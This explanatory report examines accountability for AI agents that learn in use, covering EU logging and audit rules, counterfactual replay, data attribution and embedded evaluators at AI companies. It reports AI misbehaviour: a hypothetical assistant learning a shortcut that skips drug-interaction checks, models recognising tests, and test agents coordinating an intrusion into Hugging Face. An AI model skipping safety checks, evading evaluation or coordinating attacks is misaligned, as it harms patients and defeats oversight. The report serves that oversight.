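The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the Act's main logging rule, which requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to monitoring the system in use and to identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification.

Article 12 of the Act doesn't mention stored lessons. It lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record details such as the time of each use and who verified the result. But a lesson that removes a safety check can amount to a substantial modification, so Article 12 is best read as requiring the refill assistant to log changes to its memory. A log of approvals alone would not identify such a modification.

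Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Both rules apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs among the records that financial services law already requires. In the refill example, the provider hosts the memory, so the clinic's duty might cover little more than its own record of requests and approvals.

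Six months is a short time to keep the logs of a system that learns. If the assistant saves the shortcut on 12 March and the provider deletes log entries as soon as they are six months old, the record of the five original refills will be gone by October, but the assistant will still be using the lesson. A patient injured that month could prove what the assistant did and perhaps what it had in memory, but not how the lesson got there. Article 18 of the Act makes providers keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a description of how the assistant was supposed to learn could remain long after the evidence of what it actually learned had disappeared.

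A sensible provider would start the retention period for a lesson's provenance records when the lesson is removed from memory, rather than when it is added. The requirement to keep records for a period suited to the system's purpose arguably already means this. Providers also have reason to be careful because, under EU product liability law, courts can presume that a product was defective if it lacked legally required logging.

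### Draft standards for logging

Technical standards should eventually settle much of the detail. The more relevant draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), went out for comment in May 2026. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require the provider to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source, which could take much longer than six months. It also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a skipped interaction check would qualify.

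For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". It also has a section on events that may indicate a substantial modification. A provider of an assistant that learns in use could hardly meet the traceability test without a history of the assistant's memory.

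A second draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, is the European edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. The version circulated in late 2025 lists events that should trigger logging, including software errors, unusual inputs and model drift, but has no separate heading for changes to an agent's memory. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. That is a good reason to record memory changes from the start, since nobody can log them afterwards.

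Neither standard was final in June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). CEN plans to publish them in May and June 2027, about six months before the logging rules begin to apply to uses such as recruitment. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply, so the people who draft the standard have considerable influence over what evidence will exist after an accident. In November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

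### When privacy law requires deletion

A full audit trail for the refill assistant would record patients' medicines and the behaviour of named staff. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need, for no longer than they need it. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

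The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including where another law requires the organisation to keep the data and where the data are necessary for legal claims. The AI Act's retention rules in turn give way to data protection law, which makes the two sets of rules circular. The most workable reading is that an erasure request does not normally override the six-month minimum. After that, the provider needs a specific reason to keep personal data, and the chance that the data might be useful later is unlikely to be enough.

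The provider can avoid much of the conflict by separating the lesson from the people whose data produced it. Suppose one of the five patients from whose refills the system learned the shortcut asks the provider to erase their data. The lesson names nobody, and an investigator does not need to know who the patient was, so the provider could delete the identifying details and keep an entry showing that an urgent refill went through without a check and received a top rating. Unusual cases would need more care, since a rare medicine and a date may be enough to identify someone.

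Hash chains make erasure harder, because removing a name from an old entry breaks every later link. One option is to store personal details outside the chain and keep only a hash of them in it. Another is to encrypt each patient's details with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be erased. Regulators may still treat the remaining hash or encrypted text as personal data, so neither method is certain to satisfy the GDPR. Nian and colleagues list several such techniques but acknowledge that they have not established which would leave records good enough for an audit.

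An injured patient may want their data kept. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who needs their data for a legal claim can ask an organisation to restrict its use rather than delete it. The patient in the refill case would be wise to make this request before the logs expire.

### Removing a harmful lesson without losing the evidence

After the injury, the provider has to remove the shortcut but keep a sealed copy of the memory. Before changing anything, it should copy the memory, the related logs and the software settings. Copying a text memory takes minutes, and the provider can suspend automatic approvals in the meantime.

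EU law supports this order of work. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for manufacturers, which would probably matter more for the refill assistant. These rules govern investigations and do not excuse a provider that leaves a dangerous lesson in use.

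In US federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise it for failing to do so. A learning system can destroy such evidence because it merges and prunes lessons automatically. Besides telling staff not to delete anything, the company would have to switch off this maintenance or save a copy of the memory before it next ran.

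Courts can also order companies directly to preserve records. In May 2025, in the copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this undermined its privacy commitments, since it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Its duty under the order to save new logs ended that September. In November, the judge ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

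The first order affected a vast number of people outside the lawsuit. In the refill case, a court could preserve the evidence with a much narrower order covering the clinic's memory, its change history and the requests that retrieved the shortcut. An order limited to outputs, like the one against OpenAI, would preserve the approval that injured the patient but could miss the learned shortcut behind it.

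## Tracing a harm to something the system learned

A log entry showing that the refill assistant retrieved the shortcut at 14:02 does not prove that the shortcut caused the approval, because the assistant might have skipped the check anyway. An investigator can test this with what researchers call counterfactual replay, running the same request many times with the shortcut in memory and many times without it, then comparing how often the harmful approval occurs.

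Easier methods are unreliable. One is to have a language model read the log and name the step that went wrong. Shah reports in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) that the best such judge found the right step only about 14 per cent of the time on Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. Another method is to look for a rise in harm as the memory grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, written as the energy company approached collapse. Violations increased both with and without memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

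### Replaying one request

The investigator first restores everything as it stood at 14:02, including the memory, the model version, the instructions and the patient's record. One set of runs uses that state unchanged. For the other, the investigator deletes the lesson and lets the assistant search its memory again, much as *MemAudit* (2026) does when it looks for poisoned memories. As a side effect, a different lesson may take the deleted one's place in the search results. A careful investigator would also try the method in *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites the memory to remove the suspect instruction and leaves the rest.

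Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant approves the dangerous refill in 30 of 200 runs with the lesson and in 2 of 200 without it. (It skips the check much more often than that, but usually notices the new medicine in the patient's record and passes the request to a clinician.) The harm rates are 0.15 and 0.01, so:

$$\text{risk difference} = 0.15 - 0.01 = 0.14$$

$$\text{excess share} = \frac{0.15 - 0.01}{0.15} \approx 0.93$$

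The risk difference is about 14 additional harmful approvals per 100 requests like this one, which helps the provider decide how urgently to act. The excess share matters more to a patient who has already been injured. About 93 per cent of the harmful approvals made with the lesson are in excess of the number expected without it.

The number of runs also matters. With 200 on each side, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the excess share is about 0.72 to 0.98. With only 20 on each side, the investigator might see three harmful runs with the lesson and none without it, but chance alone would put all three on the lesson's side about one time in nine.

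### When the excess share is a probability of causation

Courts have faced a similar calculation in cases about smoking. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, distinguish general causation (can this agent cause the disease?) from specific causation (did it cause this person's disease?). South Korea's Supreme Court held that a statistical link between smoking and lung cancer could not by itself settle the specific question, since a smoker may have had other risk factors. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, disagrees, and argues that the link at least sets a minimum:

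$$PC \geq 1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

Here *PC* is the probability of causation and *RR* is the relative risk, the harm rate with exposure divided by the rate without it. In the refill example, *RR* is 15, which gives the same *PC* of 0.93.

The excess share equals the probability that the approval would not have happened without the lesson if all of these conditions hold:

- The replay reproduces the original situation, and the two sets of runs differ only in the lesson.
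- The accident was a typical run with the lesson, and no other evidence about it points either way.
- The lesson never prevents a harmful approval that would otherwise have happened.

The 0.93 figure is a minimum if only the last condition fails, but if the log shows the interaction database was down at 14:02, the second condition fails and the figure may be much too high. Broadbent also points out that something can cause a harm that would have happened anyway, so the true probability of causation may be higher than the excess share. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to equate the two.

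Civil courts commonly ask whether causation is more likely than not (a probability above 50 per cent). The excess share exceeds 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2, as it easily is for the refill lesson. But a lesson that raised the harm rate from 10 to 15 per cent would account for only a third of the harmful approvals, an excess share of 0.33, so no patient could prove causation from the replay alone. EU product liability law does allow courts to presume causation in some cases. The replay also covers only the link from the lesson to the approval. Doctors would still have to show that the drug interaction caused the injury.

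Replay gives more direct evidence about an individual case than a study of smokers can, because an investigator can rerun the same patient's request but can't rerun a smoker's life.

### Can an investigator recreate the afternoon?

A run restarted from a saved state can differ from the original even when nothing has been edited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed program in place of the language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers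 that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run. They therefore want investigators to measure how well an unedited replay matches the original run before drawing any conclusion from an edited one.

Exact matching is often impossible with a model that another company hosts. Shah notes that such models' outputs vary even on settings meant to remove randomness, so his method repeats each run and reports how often the replay chooses the same action as the original. In the refill example, even a perfect restoration would reproduce the harmful approval in only about one run in seven. An investigator also needs a rule for discarding faulty runs. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tests robots with two different memories and identical current inputs. It excludes faulty pairs regardless of what the robot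 did, which keeps the tester from dropping inconvenient results.

Outside services further complicate the replay. It must not send a real prescription to a pharmacy, so the investigator has to replace the live services with recorded responses. But without the lesson, the assistant will usually query the interaction database, and there is no recorded response to use because the assistant didn't query it on the day. Today's database may contain warnings that it lacked in April, so the investigator would need an archived copy from that date and some idea of how quickly the service was responding.

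### Lessons that act together

Removing one lesson at a time can give the wrong answer if two lessons interact. Suppose lesson A is the shortcut. In the first case, lesson B says to treat requests from long-standing patients as urgent, and harm requires both lessons. In the second, lesson B is the same shortcut in different words, so either lesson is enough to cause harm. The table gives invented harm rates for both cases.

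| Case | Neither lesson | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm requires both | 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Either is enough | 1% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the harm requires both lessons, removing either one cuts the rate by 14 points, so each appears to account for the whole effect. If either lesson is enough to cause the harm, removing only one doesn't change the rate, so both appear harmless. The second case may be more common, since an agent can easily save the same shortcut several times.

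Shah's tool handles interacting steps in an agent's run by calculating Shapley values, which average what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be added. Shah tested it only on artificial examples. In one, where two steps caused harm only jointly, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45 out of a total effect of 0.91, which is nearly exact. The method would give lessons A and B seven points each in both rows of the table, although deleting one lesson would have protected the patient only in the first. An investigator should therefore report the rates for each combination as well. Ten lessons have 1,024 combinations, so some sampling is unavoidable.

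Testing a memory with only a few runs can miss a real cause. Pan and colleagues compare three pairs of runs for each memory and take a majority vote, which suits training a fast detector. If the pairs were independent, that vote would miss the refill lesson more than nine times in ten, because most runs end harmlessly even with the lesson.

Lessons can also combine before the agent retrieves them. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant merges emails about two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a summary that gives a range, then tells a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting the summary could show that it caused the reply, but to find the source of the mistake, an investigator would have to examine the two emails and how the software merged them. Sometimes no single lesson causes the harm, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with harmless memories.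 The investigator then has to compare how the assistant behaves with its whole memory and with none.

### Learning held in the weights

For a harmful tendency in a model's weights, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without the suspect data, but *Concept Influence* (2026) describes doing this for one training example at a time as prohibitively expensive even for small models. Researchers therefore estimate the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes datamodels, which train many models on random parts of the data and work out statistically how much each example matters, and a cheaper approximation called TRAK. Influence functions avoid retraining altogether:

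$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is a training example and *z′* is the output under investigation. Each ∇*L* is a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most affects the model's error on that item. *H* describes how the error curves around the trained weights. The score is high when training on *z* would have made *z′* more likely.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such scores find the right data. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full set of texts and one on the same set without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They looked at items that only the full model had learned. For one point of grammar, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences carried the right pattern, but for another only 30 per cent did. The best result for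 facts was 35 per cent. Many of the other sentences were related, for example mentioning Paris but not France. The researchers warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Their largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens (pieces of words), which is tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also reports that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight data. Better tests are appearing, such as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which uses invented facts that a model could have learned only from the documents stating them. For now, a high influence score helps an investigator decide where to look but proves little by itself.

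Scores for single examples also tend to miss the combined effect of many examples, so they may not explain a tendency such as the bank's refusal of young applicants. But a lending model is usually small, so an investigator who suspects one batch of records could retrain the model 20 times with the batch and 20 times without it, and compare the refusal rates. For a large language model, the practical option is to compare saved versions from before and after an update. That comparison can show which update was harmful, but not which data was responsible.

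### Audita: grading the participants

Finding the lesson still leaves the question of how much each participant contributed. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for accidents that involve several AI agents, machines and human supervisors. Each participant signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, the software discards commands that never took effect. It then looks for the smallest set of messages or omissions that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, and reruns events to confirm the result. The grade is

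$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where *X* is the set of causes that must change together and *W* is the set of other facts that the calculation holds fixed. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, each gets one half. Audita finds a participant culpable only if it both contributed to the harm and broke a duty that someone had registered in advance.

Du and Chen tested this on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. The error in the table is the total difference between the reported grades and the correct ones. Shah's tool and *CausalFlow* (2026) use single-change replay, which replaces one step and reruns everything after it.

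| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the log | 0.589 |
| Single-change replay | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties, without the correct answers to the problems | 0.159 |

Audita also made no errors on five types of simulated robot accident based on public records. In 300 simulated accidents that had no culprit, it never named one, while the language-model judges always did.

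These results are less impressive than they look, because Du and Chen defined the correct grades using the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. The low error therefore shows that Audita applies the theory well, but a court might prefer another theory. Audita also depends on replay. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, it identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than any of the three language-model judges. Audita tracks messages between participants, so the refill assistant's provider would also have to record each saved lesson as a signed message.

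Duties matter more than one would expect from the mathematics. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They describe the output as evidence for courts and insurers, "not an apportionment of legal liability".

### Explicit provenance

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to calculate responsibility for companies and people directly. They define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm ω as

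$$\kappa(p, \omega, \tau) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

where τ is the course of events and $\tau_{-p}$ is the same course without that party's relevant decisions. This is the risk difference again, with a party's decisions removed instead of a lesson. A party receives a share of responsibility only if someone reasonably informed in its position could have foreseen the harm. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap. A "responsibility tensor", in effect a large table, divides the shares further by party, harm and dimension, such as law or ethics.

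The experiments test much less than this. Hu and colleagues built monitors that predict when an agent is about to fail and tried them on four sets of tasks. The monitors did much better than chance and than a language model not trained for the job, so they could be useful for stopping an agent in time. But failing a task is different from harming someone, and no experiment removed a party's decisions to see what changed. In one worked example, a web agent types a poorly chosen search query, and the paper attributes this to the developer of the agent's skill without a replay to support it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the tensor takes human judgement.

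### From the lesson to a person

In the refill case, for example, the assistant would never have saved the shortcut if either the staff had not given it top ratings or the provider had not decided to save lessons automatically. If the harm rate would have been 0.01 in either case, the staff and the provider each have a causal contribution of 0.14, the same as the lesson itself, because the formula does not divide the effect between them.

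It is even harder to trace a harm to an omission. The clinic never asked to see the lessons, and an investigator can't find out by rerunning the assistant whether a busy pharmacist would have read lesson 412 and rejected it. Even a confident answer would not establish that the clinic should have asked or that the provider should have offered, because that depends on what each could have known and what each owed the patient.

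## Who audits a system that keeps changing

Records of learning help only if someone other than the engineers who built the system reads them. For the refill assistant, that could be the provider's internal audit team, an audit firm the provider hires, outside researchers it lets work in its offices, or a public authority. All of them face the difficulty that the assistant may save a new lesson the morning after the audit, whereas a company's accounts for last year stay the same once audited.

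### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to publish | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Low: the company employs it, though it can report to the board and not to the engineers | Potentially everything | Usually none | Whatever the board gives it |
| Paid outside auditor | Moderate: a separate firm, but the company chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract or a law provides | Usually up to the client, unless a law requires publication | Little beyond refusing to approve |
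| Embedded evaluator | Moderate: a separate organisation that works inside the company by invitation | Can come close to an employee's | Publishes findings, subject to agreed redactions | None, since the company can end the arrangement |
| Public authority | High, if it has its own budget and experts | Whatever the law lets it demand | Set by law, with protection for trade secrets | Can order access and corrections, and often impose fines |

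A public authority has the most power of any auditor but usually knows the system least well. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if those prove insufficient. The Act does not mention an agent's memory, but Article 21 gives authorities access to the system's automatic logs, so providers have another reason to log every change to the memory.

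An auditor's options also depend on when the audit takes place. Nian and colleagues point out that before release an auditor can inspect code and settings but not how the system behaves in use. During use, someone can watch the system and stop it, but normally only the company's own staff and embedded evaluators are present. Afterwards, an auditor can only collect whatever evidence has survived.

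### Dividing the work inside a company

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Commitment 8 of that chapter concerns who inside the company answers for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities:

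- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks that come from one's own work.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and keeping track of the risks.
- **Assurance:** checking whether the company's way of managing risk works, usually through internal audit.
- **Oversight:** supervising all of this, normally at board level.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They need the computing power because replaying a single refill can take hundreds of runs.

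The code would bind the refill assistant's provider only if it also developed such a model, but the same division of responsibility would suit it. Whoever decided to turn staff ratings into lessons would own the risk, and someone else would check the lessons. In a small company, one engineer might do both and so would be auditing their own decision.

### Why an audit expires

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Some dangers arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo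 Research does embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the argument is even stronger for an agent that keeps learning after release, because its memory may be empty on the day it is released.

The simplest trigger for a new audit is elapsed time. In the invented record of the refill shortcut, the assistant saved the lesson on 12 March and the provider withdrew it on 3 April. One audit a year, on a random day, would have about a 6 per cent chance of falling within those 22 days, and four a year would have about a 24 per cent chance. A later auditor could still find the lesson in the memory's history, but the patient would already have been injured.

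A provider could instead arrange an audit after every 50 new lessons, say, so that busy assistants get more attention than idle ones. But the number of lessons is a poor guide to the danger, since one well-rated refund was apparently enough to spoil the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A single lesson that affects a safety step should therefore trigger at least a limited review.

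The third possible trigger is measured drift, a change in what the system actually does. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose this measure for groups of AI agents in banks:

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{observed}} \parallel P_{\text{expected}})}{\log 2}$$

Here $P_{\text{expected}}$ describes how often each kind of behaviour should occur, $P_{\text{observed}}$ how often it does, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. $M_2$ is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. In one simulation that the researchers built for the purpose, a monitor of this kind raised the alarm earlier than one triggered by forbidden outcomes. They present this as a demonstration and do not claim that the monitor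 would work in a real bank.

The result depends heavily on which behaviour the auditor measures. Suppose the refill assistant should skip the interaction check on 1 per cent of requests, but the shortcut makes it skip the check on 72 per cent of urgent ones. For urgent requests alone, $M_2$ falls to about 0.52, an obvious drop. If urgent requests are only 5 per cent of the total and the auditor measures all requests together, $M_2$ is still about 0.99. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance to measure urgent requests separately.

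Auditing each agent separately can also miss harm that the agents cause together. In an example from de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, several lending agents all mark down applicants with short credit histories because those applicants' scores are less certain. Each agent treats applicants with the same marked-down score alike, so each passes its own consistency check. But together the agents reject many more people with short histories than equally creditworthy people with long ones.

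The best arrangement would probably combine the triggers, with a fixed date as a backstop in case the drift monitor fails. It would also help to audit things that change less often than the memory. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. A claim that the assistant's memory contains no dangerous lessons could be out of date within a day, but if the clinic's ordering system rejects any approval without an interaction check, that stays true until someone changes the system, whatever the assistant learns.

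### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the material and publish their conclusions.

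EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff would work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report.

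METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence, including internal data, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and described the important gaps. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Deeper access probably contributed to the redactions, since the evaluators saw more secret information.

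Access of this kind can still produce public criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had accepted an earlier risk report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader of the public summary could hardly have caught.

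Redactions would be harder to accept after an injury. An evaluator can reasonably publish an overall judgement on research speed without the figures. In the refill case, the most important evidence is the exact wording of the lesson and the date it entered the memory, and a provider could call both confidential.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and because accountants with similar social ties to a client would have to withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for power, because a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave.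 Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each has its own subject and terms. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

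Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week examination of how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. The work starts in early December, and OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who do it. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report and hears disputes about redactions.

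Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

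That rule would matter a great deal in a case like the refill assistant's. A log can show that nobody reviewed lesson 412, but it probably can't show that an engineer had suggested a review and a manager had turned it down. If nobody had written this down, an evaluator would have to learn it from the engineer or the manager and could not report it without the company's confirmation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to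 speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The programme is a pilot, and none of the assessors had published results from it by early December.

### An investigation after the event

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California later sued OpenAI over the incident. The case is a useful example of an outside audit after something has gone wrong, although it didn't involve a product that had learned from its customers.

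Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had coordinated the attack through a shared message board.

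OpenAI had published its own technical report, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it left the main questions mostly unanswered and found METR's far more revealing. The investigation was possible because the agents' messages had survived. More than 70,000 messages and files remained from less than a week, far more than three people could read closely in six days.

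The message board worked somewhat like a shared memory because agents could act on what others had posted. Examining one agent alone would have revealed little about the attack. The same would be true at a company that runs many assistants from one store of lessons.

The investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to get access. An injured patient could not count on the refill assistant's provider to be as cooperative, particularly once its lawyers were involved.

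### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a continuous audit. The provider of a high-risk system must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether the system still complies. Deployers may supply some of the data. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, which an authority can ask to see because it is part of the technical documentation.

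A plan for the refill assistant could include the drift measure for urgent requests, a limit that triggers a review, and the name of the person who must act. But Article 72 leaves the monitoring to the provider. If the provider measures only speed and staff satisfaction, the shortcut will look like an improvement. An authority would have to read the plan closely to notice that interaction checks were missing.

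Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must notify the national authority once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can file an incomplete report and finish it later, which is useful for a learning system because reconstructing its memory may take weeks.

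If the refill assistant counts as a medical device, the patient's injury would be reported mainly under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has similar deadlines. The AI Act then requires separate reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. The clinic must also tell the provider about a serious incident.

Both sets of rules depend on somebody suspecting the assistant. Doctors treating a patient for a drug interaction may assume that a clinician approved the refill. Requests from 60 other people also retrieved the lesson. If those people came to no harm, their refills would not count as serious incidents under the AI Act, even though those refills are the best early evidence of what the assistant had learned. A good monitoring plan would record such near misses anyway.

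### What mandatory audits have achieved

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

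If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an auditor could find nothing wrong with a tool that had learned to reject older applicants. An employer that retrained its tool every month could also use a dozen versions in a year with only one audit.

Compliance appears to have been very low. In early 2024, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They called the absence of documents "null compliance" because they could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs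 do.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rejected by software may not know that software was involved.

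The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the platform's legal duties, including several that concern recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Platforms must disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user, and assess the risks these systems create. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out what it will do.

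To keep auditors independent, the Act bars firms that sold the platform other services on the matters under audit in the previous year, and it limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same platform. But the platform still chooses the firm. The Act also sets few measurable standards for recommender systems, so much depends on what the platform and its auditor accept as compliance.

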